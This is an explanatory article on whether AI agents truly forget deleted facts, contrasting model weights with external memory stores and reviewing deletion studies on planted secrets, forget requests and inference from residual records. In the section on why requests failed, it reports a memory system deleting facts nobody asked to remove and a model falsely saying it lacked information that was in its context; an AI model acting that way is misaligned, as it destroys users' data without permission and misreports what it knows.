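# Which knowledge lives in a model's weights and which in its external memory, and what that means for deletion

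## Where an agent's knowledge is kept, and what deleting it means

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a file system. Its knowledge is stored in two places. The model's weights are the billions of numbers set during training, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model. External memory consists of the files, database entries and summaries that the agent writes as it works and reads back later. When someone asks an agent to forget something, software usually deletes records from the external memory and leaves the weights unchanged. Whether the agent then loses the fact depends on where it was stored. An agent can't produce an office door code that a user once typed in after every record of the code is deleted. But it can still name the capital of France after every record that mentions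 Paris is deleted, because that fact is also stored in the weights.

External memory exists because a language model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. The model produces each answer from a text called its context, which contains the instructions, the question, the conversation so far and anything else the surrounding software adds. *Using agent memory*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says that each session starts with a fresh context by default, and that whatever the agent built up is lost at the end unless a memory store preserves it. External memory matters more as agents run for longer. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that sleep most of the time, wake when an event such as a scheduled task arrives, work, and save information about that work for the next run. This cycle can repeat indefinitely, and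 what the agent learns along the way has to be stored in its records.

*AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey that compares agents' memory with the brain's, calls knowledge in the weights *parametric memory* and the context *working memory*.

### Facts in the weights

During training, a language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the tokens that really came next more probable. A sentence about Angela Merkel's mother tongue changes a great many weights by tiny amounts, and sentences about other people then change many of the same weights again. Training produces a calculation that tends to give the right word when it receives the start of the sentence about Merkel, but it never writes a line reading "Merkel: German".

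In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) traced that calculation through two openly available models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. These models pass text through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the lists of numbers that represent the words. According to the earlier work they draw on, early layers gather the pieces of the name at its last token, further processing adds facts about the person at that position, and the model then selects the fact the question asks for at the end of the prompt.

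To find out which layers the model needs to recall a given fact, they ran the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" alongside the same prompt about Bill Gates, for whom the answer is English. They then replaced the values in chosen layers of the Merkel run with values from the Gates run. If the model still answered German, it didn't need those layers. In their worked example, the search could skip from the input to layer 4 but not to layer 5, because the longer jump changed the answer to English.

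For most of the facts tested, the model needed several layers to produce the answer, often with gaps between them. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers, deeper and longer than the usual one, that produced the same answer. Deleting a fact from the weights therefore requires dealing with these alternatives too. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that different parameters support the same fact when the task changes, so a fact that fails to appear for one form of question may still appear for another.

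Some evidence points the other way. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) searched seven models for "entity cells", single neurons that respond to one person or thing. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing such a cell erased recall about its matched entity but did not affect recall about other entities. The causal effect varied across model families, however, and an entity cell is very different from an entry for a single fact, because suppressing it removes what the model can recall about the entity generally. The facts about an entity could be stored across layers and still be recalled through one cell.

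Weights also have limited capacity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) collects estimates ranging from about 2 to about 3.6 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with eight billion parameters holds 2 to 3.6 gigabytes, a small fraction of its training text. A model is likely to retain facts repeated across thousands of pages but much less likely to retain a detail from one obscure page, so it is hard to predict whether it can supply a particular document's contents from its weights.

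### Records outside the weights

An agent's external memory is much easier to understand than its weights. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) describes the usual loop. During one session, the agent writes something to an external store. In a later session, it queries the store, which returns similar entries, and the software puts those entries into the context. Selecting entries and placing them in the context is called retrieval.

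Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes a version that uses ordinary files. In its example, a user asks for help with a customer service ticket. The model sends a command to list its memory directory, and the application around it runs the command and returns two file names, one of them for a set of customer service guidelines. The model opens that file with a second command and drafts a reply based on the guidelines, which include a rule to address customers by their first name. The tool also has commands to create, edit, rename and delete files. Some software loads records in advance, without a request from the model. For example, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its own notes into every session.

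The agent can also answer the Merkel question by this second route. Suppose a user preparing a quiz once told the agent that Merkel's mother tongue is German, and the agent saved the line in a file of quiz answers. Weeks later, in a new session, the user asks the question again. The agent lists its directory and opens the quiz file, which adds the line to the model's context, and the model copies the answer, "German", from there. The weights would have produced the same answer without the file, so the user can't tell from the reply which route the agent used. If the user had asked for the office door code instead, the agent could have answered only from a file.

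*Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) writes the arrangement as a formula, here in slightly simpler notation:

y ~ f_θ( x ⊕ R(M, q) )

The language model f_θ, with weights θ, produces the output y from the current question and instructions x combined (⊕) with R(M, q), the text retrieved from external memory M for the query q. Deleting a record from memory makes M smaller but leaves θ unchanged, so it can change the answer only by changing what R returns. The reply can stay the same after a deletion, either because retrieval would never have fetched the record for this question or because the weights supply its content anyway.

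Xu, Dai and Zhang compare an agent's external memory to a diary. A person who writes a lesson down can use it only when they look it up, whereas a person who has absorbed it can use it in any situation. They mean this as a criticism, since an agent with a growing store still starts every session from the same weights. But this separation also makes deletion easier, because someone can remove an entry from the store without changing the weights. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) asks of knowledge kept in weights, "where exactly in the weights is the user's birthday stored?", and gives easier deletion as one reason why most deployed agents keep what they learn in stores that people can inspect.

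The separation holds only while the weights stay fixed. *Dual-Layer Agentic Memory with Fast Write Routing and Slow Consolidation* (2026) proposes a system that uses external memory as a quick, editable buffer and later trains some of its contents into the model's weights. Deleting the external record after that transfer would leave the trained-in version behind. Xu, Dai and Zhang also favour a separate, controlled channel of this sort, but acknowledge that such designs are still uncommon and experimentally immature.

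### Four places a fact can be

Where a piece of knowledge came from is a fairly good guide to where it is kept. General facts and skills such as grammar, arithmetic and programming come from training, which stores them in the weights. Conversations, users' secrets and notes on unfinished tasks come from use, and they enter external memory if the agent saves them. But the two sources overlap. An operator can fill a memory store with reference documents before any agent runs, and a user can paste in a famous text that was also in the training data. Some providers also train later models on users' chats, which can put private facts in the weights.

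The knowledge behind a single record may be split between the model's weights and its external memory. Anthropic's guide to memory stores gives a sample entry telling the agent that reports use GAAP formatting (the American accounting rules) and that dates follow ISO-8601, an international standard. A capable model can explain ISO-8601 from its weights, but only the record holds the fact that this team wants its dates in that form. Deleting the entry removes the team's rule but not the model's knowledge of the standard.

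For any one fact there are four possibilities.

| Where the fact is | Example | With the records present | After complete deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | A national capital that no record mentions | Correct, from the weights | Correct, as before |
| External memory only | The user's office door code | Correct if retrieval finds the record | Lost |
| Both | A national capital that also appears in the notes for a trip | Correct, by either route | Correct, from the weights |
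| Neither | The door code of a building that nobody has mentioned | A guess, or an admission of ignorance | The same |

The row for facts held in both places causes the most confusion. A user who deletes the trip notes and then hears the agent name the capital may suspect that the deletion failed, when the notes are gone and the agent knows the capital from its weights. The row for facts held in neither place can lead to the opposite mistake. If an agent cannot give a door code after deletion, a user may conclude that the deletion worked, even though the agent could not have given the code beforehand. Users make both mistakes when they look only at the agent's answer after deletion.

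### Measuring the effect

Three percentages avoid both traps. Take a set of questions, and let A_on be the share that the agent answers correctly with the records present. Let A_del be the share it answers correctly after the deletion, and A_off the share with external memory disabled altogether. The run that yields A_off is the memory-off test, and it estimates what the weights can do alone. The effect of the deletion is

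A_on − A_del.

If the deletion is complete, and no other record helps or misleads the agent on these questions, A_del should be close to A_off. The effect is then about A_on − A_off, which a tester can calculate before deleting anything.

In an invented example, an agent is asked for a door code many times, in varied wording. It answers correctly 90% of the time with its records, missing the rest because retrieval sometimes opens the wrong file, and 0% of the time with memory disabled. A complete deletion should therefore lower its score by about 90 percentage points. The agent also has national capitals in its notes, but it scores 99% on those with the records and 98% without them, so deletion should lower that score by only about one point. On a hundred questions, that is a difference of one answer, which could easily be due to chance.

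When A_del does not land on A_off, the gap is informative. The effect splits into two parts:

A_on − A_del = (A_on − A_off) − (A_del − A_off)

The first bracket is what the records were contributing, and the second is how much of that contribution remains. Suppose the agent had also copied the door code into a summary of the user's working week, and it still answers 35% of the questions after someone deletes the original note. The deletion lowered the score by 55 points, but 35 points of memory-based knowledge remain. The weights cannot account for those 35 points, because the agent answered none of the questions with memory off.

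The effect can also be negative. If a careless note gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, the agent might answer that question correctly 40% of the time with the note and 98% without it. Deleting the note would then raise its accuracy on that question by 58 percentage points. An average over many questions can hide such effects. If the records correct ten answers in a set of a hundred questions and make ten others wrong, A_on equals A_off, as though the memory had no effect. Comparing the results question by question shows both groups.

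A model can get some answers right by guessing. A guess at a random four-digit code is right once in ten thousand tries, so an A_off of 0% for a door code is easy to interpret. On a multiple-choice exam with four options, a model that has learned nothing relevant still scores about 25%, so only the part of A_off above that level is evidence of knowledge in the weights.

The memory-off test has weaknesses. Disabling memory is not quite the same as emptying it, because Anthropic's memory tool adds an instruction telling the model to look in its memory directory first, and that instruction stays in place when the directory is empty. An agent that finds an empty directory might reply that it has no record of the matter, when the same model without the tool would have answered from its weights. A low A_off can also understate what the weights hold, because different parameters support the same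 fact in different tasks, so a tester should ask in more than one form. And if the agent succeeds both with and without memory, the test cannot show whether it used its memory or its weights when both were available. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of removal methods, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) call for testing generation both with and without retrieval before anyone claims that a whole system has lost a piece of information. They also call for checks on caches and replicas, which question-and-answer scores would miss.

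### Three things a deletion may be for

People who ask for a deletion may want different things. One may want the record removed so that nobody can read it in the store, another may want the agent to stop stating the fact, and a third may want the agent to be unable to work it out. Xu, Du and colleagues draw much the same distinction between deleting a record, suppressing a response and preventing the record from influencing later actions, and they point out that each outcome needs its own evidence.

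Whether a record is gone depends on what remains in storage, and removing it can take more than one command. In the Claude memory stores, every change to a memory creates a version that nobody can edit, and those versions remain after the memory is deleted. Anthropic keeps them for 30 days, and the recent ones for longer, so that an operator can audit or restore what the agent wrote. Someone with access can read an old version and write its content back. To clear a leaked password from the history, the operator has to delete or overwrite the memory and then redact the old versions. Redaction removes their content but keeps the log of who changed what.

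An agent can be stopped from stating a fact without deleting anything. An instruction never to mention the door code, or a filter that blocks it in the output, may reduce A_del to zero while the record remains in its file. The agent may state the code again as soon as someone words a question in a way the filter misses. An agent can also keep stating a fact after its record has been fully deleted, because the weights supply it or because a derived copy, such as a profile summary, still exists.

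The most demanding aim is to prevent the agent from working a fact out. A user may delete the note of her date of birth but leave another, dated 3 May 2026, that records an order for her fortieth birthday cake, to be delivered that day. The agent could then calculate her date of birth by subtraction. Or she may delete her home city but leave a remark that she can see the Eiffel Tower from her kitchen. No record now names the city, and the weights contain nothing about her, but the agent can combine the remark with its general knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The table of four possibilities doesn't cover such cases because it sorts facts by where they are stored, not by what an agent can infer. Xu, Du and colleagues use the term *derivational residue* for leftovers that allow such reconstruction. They distinguish it from content that remains readable and from *behavioral residue*,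 which continues to shape decisions. A meal plan that still avoids nuts after the user has deleted the note of her allergy would be an example of behavioral residue.

A_del in its plain form uses direct questions, so it tests only whether the agent still states the fact. To test whether the agent can work the fact out, a tester also has to ask indirect questions. Even if the agent fails many of these, it might still work out the fact from a combination of records that the tester hasn't tried.

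### Unlearning

If a fact is stored in a model's weights, no operation on external memory will remove it. Unlearning is an attempt to remove it by changing the weights so that the model behaves as if it had never trained on certain data. Xu, Du and colleagues define exact unlearning by comparison with a retrained model. They divide the training data into a forget set, which should be removed, and a retain set, which should be kept. Retraining from scratch on the retain set alone can produce different weights each time, because training involves random choices. Unlearning is exact only if it produces weights with the same probability distribution as this retraining. Matching a retrained model's answers to a finite list of questions is not enough. Since retraining a large model is often infeasible, most practical methods adjust the existing weights to approximate the result.

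*Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory mechanisms, lists explicit deletion among the ordinary operations on external memory. It describes knowledge in the weights as harder to locate and says it may need re-editing or retraining. A memory store may belong to one user or project, but everyone who uses a model commonly shares the same weights, so a poorly executed change to them can damage answers for people who didn't request the deletion.

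Unlearning a fact from the weights and deleting it from external memory are not interchangeable. Unlearning can't remove a door code that was never in the training data, and deleting trip notes won't make a model forget a capital city. A fact stored in both places would have to be removed from both. Xu, Du and colleagues use the term *split forgetting* for cases where a fact is removed from one place but still exposed through another, as when a model no longer produces an address from its weights but then reads it from an old file.

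## A secret or personal fact that a user told the assistant

A door code that a user typed into a chat should be the easiest kind of fact to delete, because it is stored only in the agent's records. If the agent still produces the code after a deletion, some record has survived.

Most personal facts are hard to use in deletion tests because an assistant can guess them. If an assistant still says a user lives in London after that fact was deleted, it may have read a leftover record, or it may have guessed a large city and been right. To rule out lucky guesses, researchers plant random strings as secrets in a conversation, delete them, and then try to retrieve them.

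### Planted secrets and five ways to delete them

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid three secrets in each chat history they took from LongMemEval, a public test of long-term memory. Each secret was a "private session token" with a random value such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829. A single guess at a value in this format has about a one in 5.6 billion chance of being right. The researchers also generated the values separately from the public histories, which a model might have seen in training. An agent that reproduces a token exactly must therefore have read it from its memory.

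The memory in these tests has two tiers. The raw tier holds the user's messages. The summary tier holds text that a model wrote from those messages, either a list of key personal facts or one sentence per session.

Storing key-fact summaries instead of raw messages protected many of the secrets even before any deletion. With Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, the testers' extraction rate was 73% when memory held raw messages and 29% when it held key facts. The agent still answered 52% of ordinary personal questions, down from 57%. The secrets were random tokens, which a summary rarely needs to include, but some summaries included them anyway, and those copies caused problems later.

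The deletion test used 50 of the histories and compared five modes. The last column gives Gemma's results with key-fact summaries.

| Mode | Raw tier | Summary tier | Secret still recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | Stays as it is | Stays as it is | 21% |
| Raw only | Loses the secret, but keeps its old search index entry | Stays as it is | 21% |
| Raw plus new summary | Loses the secret and gets a new index entry | A model rewrites the affected summaries from the cleaned messages | 0% |
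| Full purge | Loses the secret, gets a new index entry, and drops any entry left empty | Same treatment as the raw tier | 0% |
| Tombstone | The word REDACTED replaces the secret | Same treatment as the raw tier | 0% |

Deleting only the raw record had no measurable effect. In the notation of the previous section, A_on − A_del is 21 − 21 = 0. With GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, 22% could still be recovered after the same deletion. When the store held raw messages and no summaries, the same deletion reduced Gemma's rate from 79% to zero. The difference was whether a summariser had run before the deletion.

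The 20% figure mostly reflects how often the summariser had copied the token, not the chance that a deletion fails, and it would change with another summariser. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, planted door codes and similar secrets in long two-person conversations and let models of different sizes write the memory. A model with 1.5 billion parameters copied 14 of 35 secrets exactly into a derived record, and a model of the same family with 7 billion parameters copied 60 of 71. If that pattern holds, deleting only the original message will more often leave a copy of the secret behind as the models that write memory get better at recording details.

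The zeros in the table need some caution too. Fifty histories is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval around Gemma's 21% runs from 15% to 26%. Chen and colleagues gave the deletion procedure the exact string to remove, so it could find every copy by searching, and their scoring also counted only exact matches. A user who wants her diagnosis forgotten supplies no such string, and a summary may describe the diagnosis in words she never used. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not test caches or look for traces in the search index itself. In their ICML conference abstract, only the full purge and the tombstone reach zero, but in the full paper, rewriting the summary does too.

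### Copies, and secrets in pieces

A second way to rule out lucky guesses is to compare the agent with a copy that never received the secret. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) ran 200 invented users through the same memory software twice. In one run, the agent received a secret code and wrote a summary, and then the original record was deleted. In the other, a neutral message replaced the secret. The researchers then asked directly for the code, once per run. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the exact code in 136 of the 200 runs with a deleted secret and in none of the 200 control runs. When the store had no summary, the agent recovered nothing.

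The summary in this test was the old records pasted together, so a full copy of the text always survived. All 136 recoveries came from the 150 users whose records stated the code whole. For the other 50, separate records held its parts, and the model never put them together. But splitting the code did not keep it safe in a follow-up experiment, where the researchers stored it as three labelled parts and made the rule for joining them public. Three models then rebuilt the exact code in 62% to 99% of cases. The complete string appeared nowhere in the memory they read, so the search-and-replace deletion that worked for Chen and colleagues would have had nothing to replace.

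When the researchers left out one of the three parts, no model produced the full code. The models still revealed the other two parts for most users, so a score that counts only complete secrets can miss a partial leak.

Scoring also hid complete leaks. In one comparison, the official scorer recorded no recoveries for Mistral 7B because the prompt asked for the answer in a format the scorer could not read. The code appeared in 77 of 104 raw replies.

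### Asking the assistant to forget

In all these tests the researchers did the deleting themselves. Ordinary users can't do that unless the product gives them a control for it. Otherwise, they write "please forget that" and rely on the assistant to find the right records. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this situation called BEMULA, which contains 50 invented dialogues, the longest with 3,500 turns, and 135 requests to forget.

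| Type of request | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | 32 | A routine physical examination in December 2024 |
| Several facts together | 23 | A plan to study critical care nursing, and the trail where the user cycles |
| A whole category | 26 | Everything about the user's finances |
| An inferred fact | 13 | How long the user has lived at her address, which she never stated |
| A period of time | 20 | Everything from around June 2024 |
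| A replacement | 21 | Forget the old favourite restaurants and remember only Italian ones |

Every dialogue also has a control version, which is identical except that small talk of about the same length replaces each deletion request and the assistant's confirmation. Suppose an agent says that it doesn't know what the user plans to study. It may have deleted the plan, but it may also have never saved it or lost its entire memory, or it may be refusing all personal questions. So the researchers ask the agent the same question in both versions. If it can't answer "critical care nursing" in the control version, it earns no credit for failing to answer after the request. The control is also needed to rule out guessing, since a model could guess facts about studies and restaurants. Chen and colleagues didn't need it for that purpose, because no model can guess a random token.

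An agent passes a request only if it reports the target as unavailable (or gives the new value, for a replacement), keeps three unrelated facts from the same dialogue, and can still learn a new fact of the same kind. It must also withstand reworded and adversarial questions about the target. A language model graded the answers, and a human annotator agreed with it on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts.

Xie and colleagues tested six memory systems, and a plain model that kept the whole conversation in its context, on up to three base models. Most combinations passed no requests, and the best, the memory system LangMem running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, passed two of 135 (1.5%).

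That pass rate is harsh by design. A request fails if the agent fails any one question. The agent gets credit for an adversarial question only if the same question drew out the fact in the control version, so a model that refuses such questions on principle gets no credit for them. The plain questions about the target are a milder measure. On those, the best memory system reached 40.6% and several stayed below 20%, while the model with the whole conversation in context reached 53.6% with DeepSeek. The conclusion that these systems rarely forget on request therefore doesn't depend on the strict scoring.

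### Why the requests failed

Most of the systems had no way to act on the deletion request. The simplest one stores every message and has no delete function, so it stored the request as another message. LightMem revises its records only offline, after the conversation. SimpleMem compresses each stretch of dialogue into notes once and never edits them. A-MEM can't delete an old note but can rewrite it when a related message arrives, which may explain why it did better than the others on single facts with one of the base models.

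Storing a user's request to forget a fact can make matters worse, because the request often repeats the fact. A user who asks the assistant to forget her examination in December 2024 creates a new record of the examination and its date. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) reports what looks like this effect in a model that kept its whole conversation in context. The model answered 89% of questions about a set of facts before the user asked it to forget them and 95% afterwards. Ohrimenko suggests that the requests had moved the facts closer to the questions.

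Mem0, a widely used memory layer, can delete records only when its extraction step identifies a message as calling for deletion, which seldom happened. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the base model, Mem0 forgot 8.5% of the targets, and its failed answers usually stated the requested values word for word. LangMem was the only system with a removal function that worked during the dialogue. That function is off by default, so Xie and colleagues had to enable it. Even then, it could remove only the notes that it had retrieved for the current batch of messages.

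Systems that did act often went too far. LangMem with GPT-5.6-Luna scored only 20% on the unrelated facts it was supposed to keep. Some of that is due to poor storage, since even in the control version, where nobody asked it to forget anything, it answered just half of the questions about the target facts. But it also deleted facts that no request mentioned, including a user's street address. The plain DeepSeek model couldn't delete anything, but it still failed 81 of the 150 questions about unrelated facts. In 66 of those cases it replied that it didn't have the information, although the whole conversation was in its context. A tester who asked only about the forgotten fact would have mistaken this kind of reply for a successful deletion.

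Replacement requests looked much more successful, with every system on the two stronger base models giving the new value at least 61.9% of the time. But the old value usually remained in the store, and adversarial questions made the systems reveal it. A user who hears "Italian" has no reason to suspect that the system still has the record of the Thai restaurants.

Much of this failure seems to happen when the system turns the user's sentence into a delete command. Yang (2026), in *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting*, sent explicit commands directly to four memory stores. Three of them passed between 89% and 99.5% of 1,000 simple cases. The fourth, which its makers designed to keep everything, has no delete function and passed none. Mem0, which both studies tested, passed 88.8% of Yang's simple cases but forgot between 8.5% and 17% of the targets when Xie and colleagues asked in ordinary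 language. That gap is very large, although the two tests aren't directly comparable, since Yang checked only whether the old text still appeared among the top ten search results.

Even with explicit commands, the same three stores passed only 63% to 68% of a harder set of cases. In these cases, an identifier might appear with different capitals or spacing, or two people might have nearly the same address.

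Chen and colleagues report complete deletion and Xie and colleagues report almost none, but these results are compatible because the studies tested different stages. Chen and colleagues started from a known string and a list of places to clean, and showed that cleaning all of those places works. Xie and colleagues started from a sentence in a chat, and most of the systems never got as far as cleaning anything. A product would have to get both stages right, and neither study measured a system that does.

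### Facts that other records imply

Even after every copy of a fact is deleted, other records can still imply it. For example, a record that a user can see the Eiffel Tower from her kitchen implies that she lives in Paris. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how much information such records hold. They put 456 secrets into long invented conversations, along with ordinary messages that hinted at each secret without stating it.

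In one example, a user wants the assistant to forget that her company hired a firm owned by the wife of the company's chief financial officer. The secret follows from four facts: the company hired the firm, a certain woman owns the firm, she is married to a certain man, and that man is the chief financial officer. Either of two messages is enough to establish each fact, so a reader can work out the secret from 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations of messages.

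Zhang and colleagues define successful forgetting with sets. Let D be the messages that state the secret outright, let 𝒮 be the collection of all the smallest combinations that imply it, and let X be the set of deleted messages. The deletion succeeds if

D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S in 𝒮.

The deletion must remove every direct statement and at least one message from every combination. In the example, deleting both messages about the marriage breaks all 16 combinations. Deleting one message about the marriage and one about the hiring breaks only some of them, because the other message about each event remains. Across the 456 secrets, the smallest sufficient deletion averaged three messages beyond the direct statement and never exceeded five.

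The researchers then deleted the direct statements and everything derived from them, but nothing else. First they asked the agents about the secret in the normal way, so that the memory system had to find the evidence itself. In a store that searches single messages, correct answers fell from 91–95% to 57–60%. Then they skipped retrieval and gave the same model all the surviving evidence. Across five memory designs and four models, the models still recovered 85% to 99% of the secrets. The questions were multiple choice, but guessing can't explain these scores. In control checks, one model recovered 0% of the secrets from the question alone and 0% from any single piece of evidence.

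Next they allowed ten more deletions per secret, twice the maximum that any secret required. A language model chose the ten from twenty candidates that the memory's own search returned for the user's request. Between 39% and 76% of the secrets remained recoverable. In the single-message store, the agent then answered only about one question in ten through its normal retrieval, but the surviving records contained enough information to answer more than four in ten. A better search or a differently worded question might expose the answers the agent missed.

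The main obstacle was finding the evidence. A search for records like the request returns messages that use the same words, but a filing that names a firm's owner shares few words with a request about the chief financial officer's wife. The twenty candidates held only about half of the evidence for a typical secret. Ohrimenko tried deleting every message above a chosen threshold of similarity to the request. A high threshold left traces behind, and one low enough to remove them also removed so much else that correct answers about unrelated facts fell from 100% to 25.8%.

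A deleted fact can also be inferred from the photos that remain. *MemLeak* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to forget that she prefers warm tropical water for diving. The agent deletes the entry and its attached photos, but her other photos still show a dive watch, a coral reef and a tropical coastline, and a model that can read images infers the preference from them. Across 300 deleted facts, photos attached to other facts allowed recovery in 12.0% of cases, compared with none when the model saw no photos. Remaining text allowed recovery in 18.3%.

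That 18.3% is far below the 85% to 99% in MemCut, probably because the tests were built differently. Zhang and colleagues deliberately gave every secret several redundant trails, whereas Wang and Zhang relied on whatever overlap their invented user profiles contained. Neither number measures how often real users leave such trails, but MemCut does show how hard a trail is to remove once it exists.

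Whether an agent has forgotten an inferred fact depends partly on the definition of forgetting. For the 13 inferred facts in BEMULA, an agent can pass by deleting the source records, or by keeping them and no longer stating the conclusion. Keeping the records fails under Zhang and colleagues' definition, because the evidence is still in the store. Which definition fits depends on whether the user wants the agent to stop stating the fact or wants nobody to be able to work it out.

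### Correct guesses after a real deletion

A model can answer correctly after deletion even if no records remain, because many personal facts are guessable. In an experiment in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026), a model answered 18 questions about stored records 200 times each. While the records were present, it answered every question correctly at least once. After deletion, it still did so for three. A model that had never stored the records produced the same three answers, so they are not evidence that deletion failed.

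In Ohrimenko's results, the share of questions that models could still answer after deletion depended heavily on the type of fact. The deletion method removed the message and every reply that the model had written with that message in view. Models then answered 2.5% of questions about users' personal facts, compared with between 1% and 1.7% for the same models without any memory. For questions about invented authors, the two models answered 27.5% and 37.5% after deletion, and 32.5% and 35% without memory. Ohrimenko checked the store by hand and found none of the answers left in it, so requiring a score of zero would have meant wrongly judging the deletion a failure.

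Wang and Zhang distinguish general knowledge from a leak by where the evidence comes from. A model that recognises Paris in anyone's photograph of the Eiffel Tower is using general knowledge. If a user asks the model to forget where she lives and it then works this out from her remaining photographs, they count that as a leak.

### When "deleted from memory" means "gone"

A deleted fact should therefore count as gone if an agent with access to everything that survives the deletion answers questions about it no better than an otherwise identical agent that never received it. That second agent would score practically zero on a random door code, but it might guess a home city correctly.

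To meet this standard, the system has to delete the right records, not just reply "I've forgotten that", and it must not store the request as a new record of the fact. It has to remove every copy of the fact, including those in summaries, profiles and paraphrases. For example, if the user repeated her code in a second message, the system has to delete it from both messages. If other records together imply the fact, the system has to change or delete enough of them to prevent the inference, or tell the user that they remain.

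Testing needs to be just as broad. A single direct question misses evidence that retrieval did not fetch, so a tester should also give the model all the surviving records that bear on the fact, as Zhang and colleagues did. The tester should read the raw replies too, since a scorer can overlook a secret that is stated openly. Questions about unrelated facts help show whether the system deleted only the intended fact, wiped the whole store, or is refusing to answer anything.

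None of these questions can show whether the data has left the disk. When Ameur and colleagues deleted their 35 planted messages in the ordinary way, all 35 secrets were still readable in the raw bytes of the storage files, because the database had marked the space as free without overwriting it. 26 of them could be recovered from the search index. In the version of Mem0 that they examined, the delete operation wrote the old text of a deleted memory into a history table. An agent might never retrieve any of this, but someone who copied the files could. Ameur and colleagues prevented this by encrypting each record with a key that depends on the records it came from, so that destroying one key also makes every derived copy unreadable. This method can't delete a copy that left the system before the user asked for the deletion.

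## Medical exam answers that the model also knows

The answer to a medical exam question, unlike a door code, also appears in textbooks, websites and revision guides, so a language model has probably learned it in training. Deleting an agent's record of the question and its answer should therefore have little effect on the agent's ability to answer it.

In *Agentic Unlearning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested II-Medical-8B, an open medical model, with an external memory of 2,000 entries. For each question, the software fetched the five entries that matched best. They used three public question sets. MedQA comes from professional board exams, MedMCQA from Indian medical entrance exams, and MedReason from seven other datasets. The memory raised the model's accuracy on all three, but by very different amounts.

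| Collection | Without memory | With memory | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 78.4% | 88.0% | 9.6 points |
| MedMCQA | 84.7% | 87.7% | 3.0 points |
| MedReason | 70.0% | 87.7% | 17.7 points |

The last column, A_on − A_off, estimates how much accuracy the model would lose if its whole external memory were wiped. On MedMCQA, the estimated loss is three correct answers per hundred questions.

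### Deleting a hundred questions

To test deletion on MedQA, Wang and colleagues removed a forget set of 100 questions from memory. Memory accuracy fell from 78% to 14% on those questions and rose from 54% to 56% on the questions they meant to keep. They do not define memory accuracy, but they discuss it in terms of retrieval quality, so it is probably the share of questions for which the memory search returns the right answer. If so, the remaining 14% could come from other entries that contain the same answer.

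So the store had lost most of what it held on these questions, but the agent could still answer most of them. Its accuracy on the forget set fell from 89.3% to 85.7% when the researchers deleted the records and left the weights unchanged.

Even that drop of 3.7 points may be mostly noise. The original agent's score had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across runs, and the other methods' standard deviations ranged from 1.2 to 5.3. Wang and colleagues don't report one for memory deletion alone. If it was also 2.0, the drop is a little over two standard errors, which isn't enough to rule out chance with three runs on each side. The agent's score also fell from 91.0% to 88.3% on test questions outside the forget set, which the deletion didn't target. Subtracting that general decline leaves a drop of about one point that is specific to the deleted items.

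The 91% also suggests that the original agent drew mainly on its weights, whether or not the answers were in its memory. Wang and colleagues describe the test questions as unseen, and the agent did slightly better on them than on the 100 questions whose answers it had stored. If it had copied its answers from memory, it should have done better on those 100.

The weights may not fully explain why the agent still scored 85.7% after the deletion, since the model with no memory scored 78.4%. If the forget set was about as hard as MedQA in general, the memory had been adding 10.9 points, and 7.3 of them remained. Those points most likely came from the entries that were not deleted. An entry about one patient with gout can help with a different question about gout, and any worked example may help the model give its answer in the expected form.

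It's also possible that the memory never contributed that much. Intelligent Internet's description of its model, *II-Medical-8B*, reports 87.8% on MedQA without any memory, close to what Wang and colleagues' agent scored with one. A different prompt, answer limit or sample of questions could explain the gap.

The same description gives good reason to expect duplication. Intelligent Internet trained the model on material generated from 10,000 MedQA questions, 183,000 from MedMCQA and 32,700 from MedReason. Wang and colleagues used the same three collections and quote almost exactly the same sizes. The developer removed training items that overlapped with its own evaluation sets, but Wang and colleagues don't say which part of each collection their questions came from. The model may well have trained on many of the questions in the forget set.

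### Changing the memory and the weights together

Since deleting records did so little, Wang and colleagues propose a method that changes both stores. It starts with a dependency graph, a map of which records came from which. Each stored conversation, summary, reflection (a note the agent writes about its own experience) and knowledge entry is a node, and a link runs from each source to whatever the agent derived from it. Let D_F be the records to delete, and let S, R and K be the summaries, reflections and knowledge entries. The items that depend on the deleted records are

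Dep(D_F) = { v ∈ S ∪ R ∪ K : some m in D_F leads to v }.

Suppose the agent has stored one exam question on gout and another on kidney stones. It has written one summary of the gout question alone and another that covers both questions. When a user deletes the gout question, the software puts the record's identifier on a blocklist, which immediately keeps the record out of search results. It then follows the links to both summaries. The gout summary has no other source, so the software deletes it. The joint summary still has the kidney stone question as a source, so the software keeps it. Finally, the software erases the original record and its entry in the search index.

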